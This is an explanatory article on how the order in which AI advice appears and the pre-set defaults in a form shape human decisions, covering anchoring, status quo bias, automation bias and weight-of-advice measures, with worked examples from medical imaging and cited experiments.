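# Order and default effects when people decide with AI advice

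## What order and default mean when a person decides with AI advice

When a person decides with the help of an AI system, the outcome depends partly on how good the advice is, but order and default effects can also change it. An order effect is a change in the decision caused by whether the recommendation arrives before or after the person has formed a judgement. A default effect is a change caused by which option takes effect if the person does nothing. Psychologists and economists described both effects decades ago, in studies of numerical guesses, investment choices and advice between people. Anyone who builds an AI tool for doctors or other professionals now has to decide when its output appears and what state the form starts in.

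One example can illustrate most of the distinctions. A doctor is reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough and a fever. On her own, she would put the chance of pneumonia at 30%. An AI tool that analyses the same X-ray puts it at 70%. The hospital can deliver the tool's advice in several ways. The software can show the 70% beside the image as soon as she opens it, hide it until she has entered her own estimate, or show it only if she clicks a button. It can also write "pneumonia" into the patient's record in advance, so that she has to delete the diagnosis if she disagrees.

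The patient, the image and the advice are the same in all these arrangements, so on the textbook account of rational choice, her decision should be the same too. Under that account, as *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) explains, neither the order of the alternatives nor their labels should affect what a person chooses.

### The steps of a decision and their order

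A decision with AI advice has up to four steps. The doctor sees the case. She may then record an initial judgement, which is her answer before seeing the AI recommendation. Next, she sees the recommendation. Finally, she makes a final decision, which is the answer that stands after she has seen everything the workflow shows. A doctor who studies the X-ray for ten seconds before looking at the recommendation may well have formed a view, but unless she records it, she hasn't committed to it and nobody can compare it with her final decision.

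A workflow is human-first when the person records an initial judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The doctor types 30%, sees the tool's 70%, and may then revise her estimate. A workflow is AI-first when the recommendation is visible before she records anything, including the common case where the image and the number appear together. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues built both versions for veterinary radiologists looking for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs (*Who Goes First?*, 2022). In the "two-step" workflow, the radiologists entered provisional answers and then clicked a button to reveal the AI output. In the "one-step" workflow, the output was on the screen from the start. The corresponding terms in radiology are "second reader", for an AI tool whose marks appear after the radiologist's own reading, and "concurrent reader", for one whose marks are visible throughout.

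The remaining order keeps the two apart altogether. With independent judgements, the person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and a rule combines the answers afterwards. The simplest rule for numbers is a weighted average. If the hospital gives the tool a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined estimate in the pneumonia case is

30 + *w* × (70 − 30).

Equal weighting (*w* = 0.5) gives 50%, and *w* = 0.25 gives 40%. Other possible rules are to order a further scan if either estimate passes 60%, or to send the case to a second doctor if the two differ by more than 20 points. People already use rules to combine human opinions. For the reference answers in their study, Fogliato and colleagues used images that 10 to 13 expert radiologists had each labelled independently, and counted a finding as present when at least half of them had identified it.

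Human-first and independent workflows look the same until the doctor enters her 30% estimate. In a human-first workflow, she then sees the tool's 70% and combines the two estimates herself, and she may give the tool's estimate any weight she likes. Researchers calculate that weight afterwards and call it the weight of advice. It measures how far the final decision moves from the initial judgement towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them. In an independent workflow, the hospital fixes the weight beforehand. The tool's estimate must also not depend on the doctor's opinion. If the tool's input includes her notes, her opinion may already have shaped the 70%, and averaging the two estimates counts part of her opinion twice.

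Advice on request does not need its own category, because the user chooses the order each time. If a doctor requests the advice before writing anything down, her workflow is AI-first. If she requests it after entering her own estimate, such as 30%, the workflow is human-first. If she never requests it, she decides alone. The order may therefore vary from one patient to the next.

### What stands if nobody acts

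A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. If an AI tool has already entered "pneumonia" in the record, pneumonia is the default. If the template starts with "no abnormality", that is the default, whatever the tool's output is. A form has no default if the diagnosis field starts blank and the doctor can't close the case without filling it in.

Defaults are easy to overlook when they do not come from the AI. In the experiment with the veterinary radiologists, every likelihood slider started at 0%. The answers to whether a finding was present and whether the radiologist wanted a colleague's second opinion both started at "No". These settings were the same in the two workflows. A radiologist who changed nothing would have reported no findings, even on an image where the AI had flagged several.

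Status quo bias is a person's preference for keeping the present or pre-set option beyond what its merits justify. A default, by contrast, is a feature of the form the person fills in. "Status quo" is also a broader term than "default". Samuelson and Zeckhauser use it to mean "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", so it can come from outside, like a diagnosis the software has entered, or from a choice the person made earlier.

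The clause about merits makes the bias hard to spot in a single case. A doctor who leaves the tool's diagnosis of "pneumonia" in the record may have checked the X-ray and agreed. She may also have reasoned that the hospital would not let the tool enter diagnoses unless it had performed well, which is a fair inference if the hospital did test it. Neither reason implies bias. Detecting the bias requires comparing many decisions on the same cases, with only the pre-set option changed.

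### Terms that are easily confused

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier figure or answer on a later judgement. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people start from an initial value and typically adjust it too little. In their account, that value can come from the wording of the problem or from the person's own partial calculation. The second source matters for AI advice because the doctor's own 30% can be an anchor, just as the tool's 70% can.

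Suppose a doctor's own estimate is 30% and the AI's is 70%, so giving them equal weight would yield 50%. In an AI-first workflow, she may start from 70% and come down only to 60%. In a human-first workflow, she may start from 30% and come up only to 40%. If she prescribes antibiotics at 50% or above, the patient gets them only in the AI-first workflow. The figures are invented, but they show how asking for the human judgement first may change the anchor without removing anchoring.

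Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output without adequately checking it against other evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, traces the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and its first applications to aviation. The term covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person adopts a wrong output, as when the doctor accepts the 70% without looking at a blood test that points the other way. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the pneumonia tool might not flag a broken rib because it wasn't designed to find one, and the doctor might take the lack of an alert to mean the rest of the image is normal.

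Anchoring, defaults and automation bias each require something different. Anchoring requires an earlier figure or answer, which can come from any source, such as a colleague's "70%" written on the request form. A default requires an option that stands if nobody acts. It doesn't require a number or a machine, since a clerk could have copied "pneumonia" from the patient's last visit. Automation bias requires an automated source, but it doesn't require a pre-filled field or, as the missed rib shows, a figure.

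All of these are often present together. If the record opens with "pneumonia, 70%, AI-generated" in the diagnosis field, the doctor sees a number, a default and an automated source. Comparing that screen with a blank one could show that the pre-filled entry changes decisions, but not why. The terms also overlap in the research literature. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a facet of automation bias, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser list anchoring among the possible causes of status quo bias. Both usages are acceptable, but a designer needs finer distinctions because the remedies differ, and removing either the 70% or the pre-filled diagnosis would leave the other on the screen.

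Overreliance and underreliance are a different kind of term, since they describe how a decision turned out. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. To apply them, somebody has to know the correct answer and turn the probabilities into yes or no, because a 70% estimate for one patient is neither right nor wrong by itself. Fogliato and colleagues displayed an AI flag whenever the tool's confidence reached 60%. By that standard, the tool's 70% counts as "pneumonia", and the doctor's 30% can reasonably count as "no pneumonia". If the patient does not have pneumonia, a doctor who switched to the tool's answer overrelied. If he does, a doctor who kept her own answer underrelied.

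The biases do not correspond one to one with these outcomes. A doctor anchored by the 70% is better off whenever the tool is right. Another may go through every piece of evidence, follow the tool for good reasons and still be wrong, which is overreliance without automation bias. Underreliance can come from an anchor at 30% or from a form that starts at "No". A change that protects doctors against wrong advice may therefore also lead them to reject some right advice, and an evaluation has to count both effects.

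### Combining the two choices

Order refers to when the doctor sees the recommendation, and the default is what the record will contain if she does nothing further. A hospital can set the two separately, so the pneumonia case can fall into any of four combinations.

| | The tool's answer stands unless the doctor changes it | The tool's answer takes effect only if the doctor enters it |
|---|---|---|
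| Human-first | The doctor enters 30%. The software then shows 70% and puts "pneumonia" in the record unless she rejects it before signing. | The doctor enters 30%. The software then shows 70% beside her answer, which stays in the record unless she revises it. |
| AI-first | The record opens with "pneumonia, 70%" already in the diagnosis field, and the doctor signs or edits it. | The X-ray opens with 70% beside it. The diagnosis field is blank and the doctor has to fill it. |

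In the lower left cell, the 70% anchor and the default both favour the tool's answer, while in the upper right, the 30% anchor and the default both favour the doctor's. Comparing only these two cells would not show how much of any difference came from the order and how much from the default. A researcher would need the other two cells to separate the two effects.

Order and default are harder to separate in practice than in the table, because a human-first workflow tends to create a default. Once the doctor has entered 30%, that answer normally stands unless she changes it. In the veterinary study, all participants began with the same pre-set answers, but by the time the AI output appeared, those in the two-step workflow had their own provisional diagnoses as the default. A designer who wanted to change only the order could clear the form after showing the recommendation and ask for the whole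 answer again, though this would take users more time and probably annoy them.

With independent judgements, the question of the default comes up after the rule has combined them. If the rule yields 50%, for example, the hospital still has to decide whether that result goes straight into the record or waits for a doctor's signature. If a doctor reviews the combined estimate and can overrule it, the estimate becomes another piece of advice, which can be presented as a suggestion or as an entry that stands unless the doctor changes it.

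### Where the research began

The three strands of research started from different problems, none of them about AI. Tversky and Kahneman were studying how people estimate uncertain quantities. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The number plainly carried no information about the answer, so participants had no good reason to let it influence their estimates. An AI recommendation usually deserves some weight, which makes it harder to say how much influence is too much.

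Samuelson and Zeckhauser were economists testing the standard model of choice. They credit the economist Richard Thaler with the first discussion of the bias, which he called the "endowment effect". Their questionnaire gave students decision problems in two forms. In the neutral version of one problem, the student had inherited money and had to choose between four investments. In the other version, the money was already invested in one of the four, and the student could leave it there or move it. A later part of the questionnaire used sequences of decisions, in which the student's first choice became the status quo for the next one. The version with money already invested resembles a diagnosis that the software has filled in, and the sequences resemble a human-first workflow.

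The usual framework for studying advice is the judge–adviser system, which comes from Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, makes the decision and is responsible for it, while one or more advisers make recommendations. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, explains that the framework filled a gap. Research on groups mostly treated the members as equal partners, and research on individual decisions left out other people, so neither was much help in understanding a decision maker who listens to advice and then decides alone. In the usual procedure, the judge forms an opinion, receives the advice and then gives a final answer, which is the human-first order. However, *Some influences upon revisions of judgment*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, notes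 that judges often, but not always, make an initial decision before the advice arrives.

This framework was easy to extend to AI advice. In many of the later experiments, as Treffenstädt points out, no adviser was present, and the judge saw only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers saved from an earlier study.

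## Measuring how far a recommendation moves a decision

### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, the standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If the doctor starts at 30%, sees the tool's estimate of 70% and settles on 50%, she has moved 20 of a possible 40 points, so the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. Staying at 30% would give a weight of 0, and adopting 70% would give 1.

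Some weights fall outside that range. A doctor who goes from 30% down to 20% after seeing the tool's 70% has a weight of −10/40 = −0.25. She may distrust the tool, or the advice may have made her look again and notice something reassuring. A doctor who goes from 30% up to 80% has a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, perhaps because the tool drew her attention to a shadow she had missed. If her own estimate was already 70%, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. When the first estimate is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large weight. A doctor who moves from 68% to 73% has a weight of 5/2 = 2.5.

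Researchers often truncate such values, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. This can shift an average in either direction. Weights of −0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.3, but 0.47 after truncation. If the −0.5 were 2.5, truncation would lower the average from 1.3 to 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues instead divided the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no truncation, but it ignores direction. The doctor who went down from 30% to 20% would score 10/(10 + 50) = 0.17, the same as if she had moved a sixth of the way towards the tool's advice.

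People usually give advice less weight than their own initial judgment. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. The average weight of advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* explains that such averages can mislead because they may combine several strategies. An average of 0.3 could mean that ten doctors each moved 30% of the way to the tool's answer, or that three adopted it and seven ignored it.

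### Two averages from the same data

The method of averaging also matters. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The players entered a forecast, saw a recommendation and then entered a final forecast. The screen attributed the recommendation to the organisation's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the recommended numbers in advance. They summarised the players' responses in two ways.

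| Adviser named on the screen | Pooled weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column shows the weight of advice calculated for each round, averaged for each player and then across players. The pooled weight is the single weight that best predicts the final forecasts across all rounds, with the smallest total squared error. It amounts to an average of the individual weights in which each counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the initial forecast and the advice, so large disagreements dominate.

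Suppose one doctor is 10 points from the advice and ignores it, while another is 40 points away and adopts it. Their average weight of advice is 0.5. The pooled weight, which weights each doctor by the square of the gap, is (100 × 0 + 1,600 × 1)/1,700, or 0.94. The higher pooled weights in the forecasting study therefore suggest that players moved a larger share of the way to the advice when the gap was large.

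The organisation's AI ranks first on one measure and last on the other, though the differences between advisers were small enough to be chance on both. No average changed by more than 0.03 under several rules for truncating and for dropping small gaps. The simple average better describes a typical response, while the pooled weight is more informative about large disagreements, where the advice can do the most good or harm. Because the two measures differ, a pooled weight of 0.65 in one study and a simple average of 0.38 in another are not evidence that the two groups behaved differently.

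### Yes-or-no decisions

When a decision has only two possible answers, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", there is no distance to measure. The easiest alternative is to count how often the final decision matches the AI's answer. But *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that common measures of reliance do not separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. Researchers therefore often look only at cases where the initial judgement and the advice differ. In these cases, either the judgement or the advice must be right.

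| | The person switches to the AI's answer | The person keeps the initial judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person initially wrong | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
| AI wrong, person initially right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Each row needs its own rate, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the denominators. The rate of correct reliance is the number of switches to correct advice, divided by the number of cases where the advice was correct and the initial judgement was wrong. The rate of correct self-reliance is the number of correct initial judgements kept, divided by the number of cases where the initial judgement was correct and the advice was wrong. Subtracting the second rate from 1 gives the rate at which wrong advice overturns a correct judgement.

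In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had online workers in Japan make 50 predictions each with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Among those with a single AI adviser, one group predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Their final answers matched the AI's at similar rates, 86% for income and 80% for reoffending. But when people initially disagreed with the AI, the income group switched to its answer 54% of the time and the reoffending group 33%.

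The income group switched to the AI's advice in 59% of cases when the advice was right and 51% when it was wrong. The reoffending group switched in 36% and 27% of cases, respectively. The income group was much more likely to follow the AI, but neither group was very good at telling when it was wrong.

Using only disagreements leaves less data. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 such trials from 27 participants. That was enough to show that people who were more confident in their initial answers were less likely to adopt the AI's, with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowering the odds by about 42%.

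### When there is no initial judgement

Every measure that separates the AI's influence from prior agreement needs the person's initial judgement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer close to the AI's could come from a large change of mind or from no change at all. An AI-first workflow does not record the initial judgement needed to tell these apart. This limitation has affected what researchers study. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty had participants answer before seeing the advice and only four showed it from the start, with some using both procedures. Yet *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes seeing the recommendation before registering a decision as common in real life.

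Adding a box for the initial judgement would turn an AI-first workflow into a human-first one, and the request itself may change what people do. The evidence on this is mixed. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, people estimated the calories in foods using other people's estimates. One study asked participants for their own estimate before showing them five others. Another showed six estimates immediately and asked only for a final answer. The average final errors were almost identical, at 76.2 and 76.0 calories, which suggests that people form an opinion even when nobody asks for one. But these were separate studies with different participants, and two groups can have the same average error while giving different answers.

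Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, did find that people who received typical advice before forming an opinion gave fewer final estimates close to it than people who judged first. In one of these experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes, 605 people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph, and the advice-first group saw the advice before the photograph. That group could not form even a private opinion first, whereas participants in the two calorie studies knew which food they were judging when the estimates appeared. This may explain the different results. The photograph experiment is also an extreme version of AI-first, since a doctor normally sees the X-ray and the tool's answer together.

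Researchers can measure the effect of order by assigning it at random and comparing final decisions. A hospital could give half its doctors the human-first version and half the AI-first version, or have every doctor use both, with each X-ray randomly assigned to one version. Randomising X-rays cancels out differences between doctors, but habits from one version may carry over to the other. In either design, initial judgements would be similar on average across the two versions if everyone recorded them, so a difference in final decisions beyond chance comes from the workflow. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) similarly compares decisions with and without AI by randomising which cases come with a recommendation, a method that needs no initial judgements.

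*Thinking Twice* (2026) shows why the comparison between groups is necessary. Its 130 participants worked without AI, with AI from the start, or with AI only after attempting the problem themselves. The last group improved between their first and final answers, but that alone could not show that attempting the problem first was better. The evidence for that is that their final answers also beat those of the group with AI from the start. However, they also sent the AI more prompts than that group, so the benefit may have come partly from using it more.

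With a third group that judges without AI, researchers could roughly estimate how much weight the advice carries in an AI-first workflow. If doctors working alone give an average estimate of 30% on an X-ray, and those who see the tool's 70% from the start average 60%, the advice has moved the group's average three quarters of the way to the tool's estimate. This does not show how far any individual doctor moved. Other measures that need only final decisions include the jump in diagnoses at the confidence level where the AI starts flagging cases, and the share of participants who defer to the AI completely.

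### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues collected initial judgements two weeks before giving the advice, instead of immediately before it. They asked 28 people who worked in pathology, including 25 pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The same people later estimated the same images again with the help of an AI tool. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The tool was a working system that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

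The AI-aided estimates were more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because some genetic tests need a sample with at least that percentage. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided decisions, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct answer 38 times. Those 38 cases give the study's automation bias rate of 7%, which is in line with the 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases where an initially correct expert received wrong advice, rather than from all 560 decisions.

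The tool looks better when scored by average error than by yes-or-no answers. The average error fell, but nine more answers crossed the 25% line from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Moving from 80% to a true value of 60% is a large improvement that doesn't change the yes-or-no score, while a slip from 26% to 24% can count as a reversal.

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that time pressure increased the AI's influence is stronger. The average on the researchers' 0-to-1 measure of movement rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. In a statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate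 and the AI's, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

The two-week gap makes it less likely that experts repeated their earlier answers from memory, but people who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and no group repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore have happened without the AI's advice, especially near the 25% line. Similarly, an expert who ignored the AI and looked at the image afresh would still tend to agree with the AI whenever both were close to the truth. Some of the weight that the model assigns to the AI may therefore reflect what the expert saw in the image.

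### Influence and bias

People should move towards good advice, but Rosbach and colleagues treat the pathology experts' movement towards the AI as evidence of anchoring. Bailey and colleagues consider a weight of 0.5 rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. By that standard, the overall weight of 0.44 that the experts gave the AI is slightly low.

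The right weight also depends on who is more accurate. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, people combine estimates according to how precise they believe each one to be. If the errors are independent and neither side consistently guesses too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

(person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (adviser's error)²],

where "error" means the typical size of each one's mistakes (strictly, the standard deviation). With equal errors, this gives 0.5. If an expert is typically out by 20 points and the tool by 10, it gives 400/500 = 0.8, and an expert who moved only halfway would be making too little use of the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly compares people's results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the information in both predictions.

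The experts gave the tool more weight under time pressure, and they had good reason to, because their unaided estimates were worse under the countdown while the tool was as accurate as before. The increase is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

The experts moved towards the AI even when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, which is a stronger argument for bias. The AI's weight in the model was 0.30 in those cases, compared with 0.74 when the AI was closer. However, the experts did not know when the AI was further off, and it is reasonable to give some weight to an adviser who is often right, even when the adviser turns out to be wrong. The gap between the two weights also does not prove that the experts could tell good advice from bad. Experts who ignored the AI and judged the images afresh would tend to land nearer to whichever was more accurate, the AI's estimate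 or their own first one, and this would produce the same kind of gap.

Randomising the order avoids much of this difficulty, because the cases are comparable and the advice is equally good in both workflows. If doctors end up at 60% in one workflow and 40% in the other, the quality of the tool cannot explain the difference, and at least one group is giving it the wrong weight, unless the workflow changes what the doctors know. For example, doctors who have to commit to an answer first may examine the X-ray more closely, which gives them a good reason to rely on the tool less.

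## Why the first judgement tends to persist

An order effect is an error only if the right answer is the same in either order. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, produces the same answer in either order, so it gives a benchmark for people's judgements.

### The Bayesian benchmark

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. Suppose one in five patients with a cough and a fever has pneumonia, so the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray are 1:4. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the doctor's own evidence has a ratio of 3 and the AI tool's output has a ratio of 6.

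| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's evidence, then AI | 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, or 43% | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, or 82% |
| AI, then doctor's evidence | 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, or 60% | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, or 82% |

Both orders end at odds of 4.5:1, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

The calculation assumes that the doctor and the tool have separate evidence. More exactly, it assumes that the doctor's finding doesn't help predict the tool's, either among patients with pneumonia or among those without it. That could be roughly true if the doctor relied on a blood test and the tool on the X-ray, but not if both relied on the same shadow in the X-ray.

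When the evidence overlaps, the second ratio should reflect only what the second source adds. Suppose the tool picks up everything the doctor sees and a little more, so that together they are worth a ratio of 6. If the tool comes first, its ratio is 6 and hers is 1. If she comes first, her ratio is 3 and the tool's is 2. The odds end at 1.5:1, or 60%, either way. Order still makes no difference, but a doctor who multiplied by both 3 and 6 would reach 82% and be far too sure. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif et al., 2019) calls agreement between several sources "illusory" when they all go back to one. Such double counting may be common with AI advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists neglected the overlap.

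Strueder and Windschitl point out that people often average probabilities instead. Averaging 43% and 60% gives about 51%, which is much too low if the evidence is separate. With separate evidence, the Bayesian doctor's weight of advice would be (82 − 43)/(60 − 43), or about 2.3, which many researchers would truncate to 1. Averaging makes more sense when the two figures are error-prone readings of the same evidence. But a simple average is also the same in either order. Combining the figures wrongly is therefore not enough to explain an order effect, which requires something to make an item count for more or less because of when it arrived.

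### Why a first answer is hard to move

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why the doctor who entered 30% before seeing the tool's 70% might stay too close to 30%.

People may adjust too little from their first judgement. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, argue that this is partly because people dislike making extreme adjustments. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, cues that plainly had no bearing on the answer changed how far people adjusted. For example, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the largest adjustment the task allowed. The mechanism is disputed. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move from an anchor in one direction only, as they would if they started at 30%, moved towards 70% and stopped too soon. This challenges one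 explanation of anchoring, but people could still end up too close to the anchor for another reason.

She may also look for evidence selectively. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines this bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. After writing 30%, the doctor might check the normal blood count before the cloudy patch on the X-ray, and then read the patch as an old scar. But disagreement can lead people to seek more evidence. In the experiments in *Seeking advice*, participants could look at as many other people's estimates as they liked before revising their own, and they looked at more when the advice was far from their first answer.

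Reopening a finished judgement takes effort. To take the AI's 70% seriously, the doctor has to re-examine an image she has already assessed, while keeping her own 30% requires no further work. If effort is the obstacle, many doctors should not change their estimates at all, and the few who reopen the case should revise theirs by a normal amount.

Commitment is another reason. Once the 30% is on record, she can't change it without visibly changing her mind. Almog tested a related pressure with 220 people who classified blurred images, saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half the participants knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched and compare it with the average. Although nobody was paid for resisting the AI, that group switched 4.5 percentage points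 less often, a drop of about a tenth, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Both groups recorded a first answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of committing to one. It suggests that people dislike being seen to switch, and switching is visible only if the workflow records the initial judgement.

Finally, the doctor knows the reasons for her 30%, but she may see only a number from the tool, not its reasoning. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue that holding a prior opinion biases the weight people give to advice. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, add that thinking hard about a decision brings one's own view more readily to mind. People who think first are therefore more likely to tell an adviser their conclusion, which makes the adviser's opinion less independent. Some of the extra weight people give their own reasons is justified. For example,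 the doctor may know that the patient has had the same shadow for ten years, while the tool may not.

Anchoring and selective search for evidence can favour whichever figure comes first, including the tool's. The effort of reopening a decision, commitment to it and better access to one's own reasons mostly protect an answer the doctor has worked out herself. More mechanisms therefore help to entrench her 30% in a human-first workflow than the tool's 70% in an AI-first one.

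### The belief-adjustment model

The first item does not always win. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a model that predicts when it will and when the last item will. In their belief-adjustment model, a person takes in evidence one item at a time and treats the current belief as the anchor for the next item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R].

Sₖ is the strength of belief after item k, from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is the strength just before it. s(xₖ) is the person's own rating of the item, and R is the reference point for that rating. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, R is 0 and the ratings run from −1 to +1. When they estimate a quantity, R is the previous belief, Sₖ₋₁, and the formula becomes a kind of running average.

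The weight wₖ depends on the current belief:

- for evidence against the claim, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁
- for evidence in favour, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁)

Here α is the person's sensitivity to negative evidence and β is their sensitivity to positive evidence, both between 0 and 1. The stronger the belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

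Suppose the doctor starts at 50%, with α and β both equal to 1, and sees one finding that supports pneumonia (+0.6) and one that counts equally against it (−0.6).

| Order | After the first finding | After the second finding |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The last finding has the most influence, an effect psychologists call recency. If both findings support pneumonia, for example at +0.6 and +0.3, the belief reaches 0.86 in either order.

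The model predicts recency when the evidence is mixed and people update after every item. It predicts primacy, in which the first item dominates, when people give a single answer at the end of a short, simple series, because they anchor on the first item and then adjust once for all the rest together. It also predicts primacy in a long series, because people become less responsive to new items as they go on. When the material is complex, people tend to process it item by item even if they give only one answer, so the model again predicts recency.

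Experiments support the prediction for mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency that grew as the conflicting items differed more in value, and that persisted after participants were trained for the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to accountants, who collect and weigh evidence about a company's books one item at a time. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes further experiments with the same model.

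Applied literally to AI advice, the model implies that the recommendation should dominate in an AI-first workflow with one simple answer at the end, because it comes first. Oddly, the model also implies that a recommendation that contradicts the doctor should dominate in a human-first workflow, because she answers after each step and the recommendation comes last. This second prediction fits poorly with Bailey and colleagues' finding that people usually give more weight to their own estimate than to advice.

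The likely reason is that Hogarth and Einhorn modelled responses to evidence, while a recommendation is somebody else's conclusion. People may revise their judgement readily when they learn a new fact, such as a blood test result, but reluctantly when they hear another verdict on facts they have already considered. The formula can fit this pattern if advice is given a low rating, but then the reluctance is explained by the rating rather than the formula. A low rating is also partly correct by the Bayesian benchmark, since a second verdict on the same X-ray usually adds less information than a new test.

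### When advice changes a person's "own" opinion

In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked students to date 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. One group guessed before seeing an earlier student's guess, and the other saw the earlier guess with the question. The results differed from the simplest account of AI-first workflows, which is that people form their own opinion, compare it with the advice and give the advice too much weight.

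In the third experiment, 88 students were asked first for their own estimate and then for a second answer that could take the advice into account. Those who had already seen the advice were told to give the first estimate as if they hadn't, but they couldn't. Their "own" estimates were a median of 20 years from the advice, compared with 55 years for students who had answered independently.

However, students in both groups combined the two estimates in much the same way. Those who saw the advice first gave their "own" estimate a weight of 0.68, and the others gave theirs 0.62. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, and a primacy effect would have gone in the opposite direction. The advice had its extra influence earlier, by changing the estimate that students took to be their own.

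The students also mistook the resulting agreement for confirmation. All of them estimated the probability that the true date lay within a fixed range around the adviser's guess. By then both groups had seen the same information, but those who saw the advice first gave an average of 54%, against 49% for the others. The true date was in the range for only 15 of the 100 events. The gap in confidence disappeared once Koehler and Beauregard allowed for how close each student's estimate was to the advice. The gaps in the first two experiments were similar, at 5 and 3 points. In the second, asking students to rate how much the advice had influenced them did not reduce the effect.

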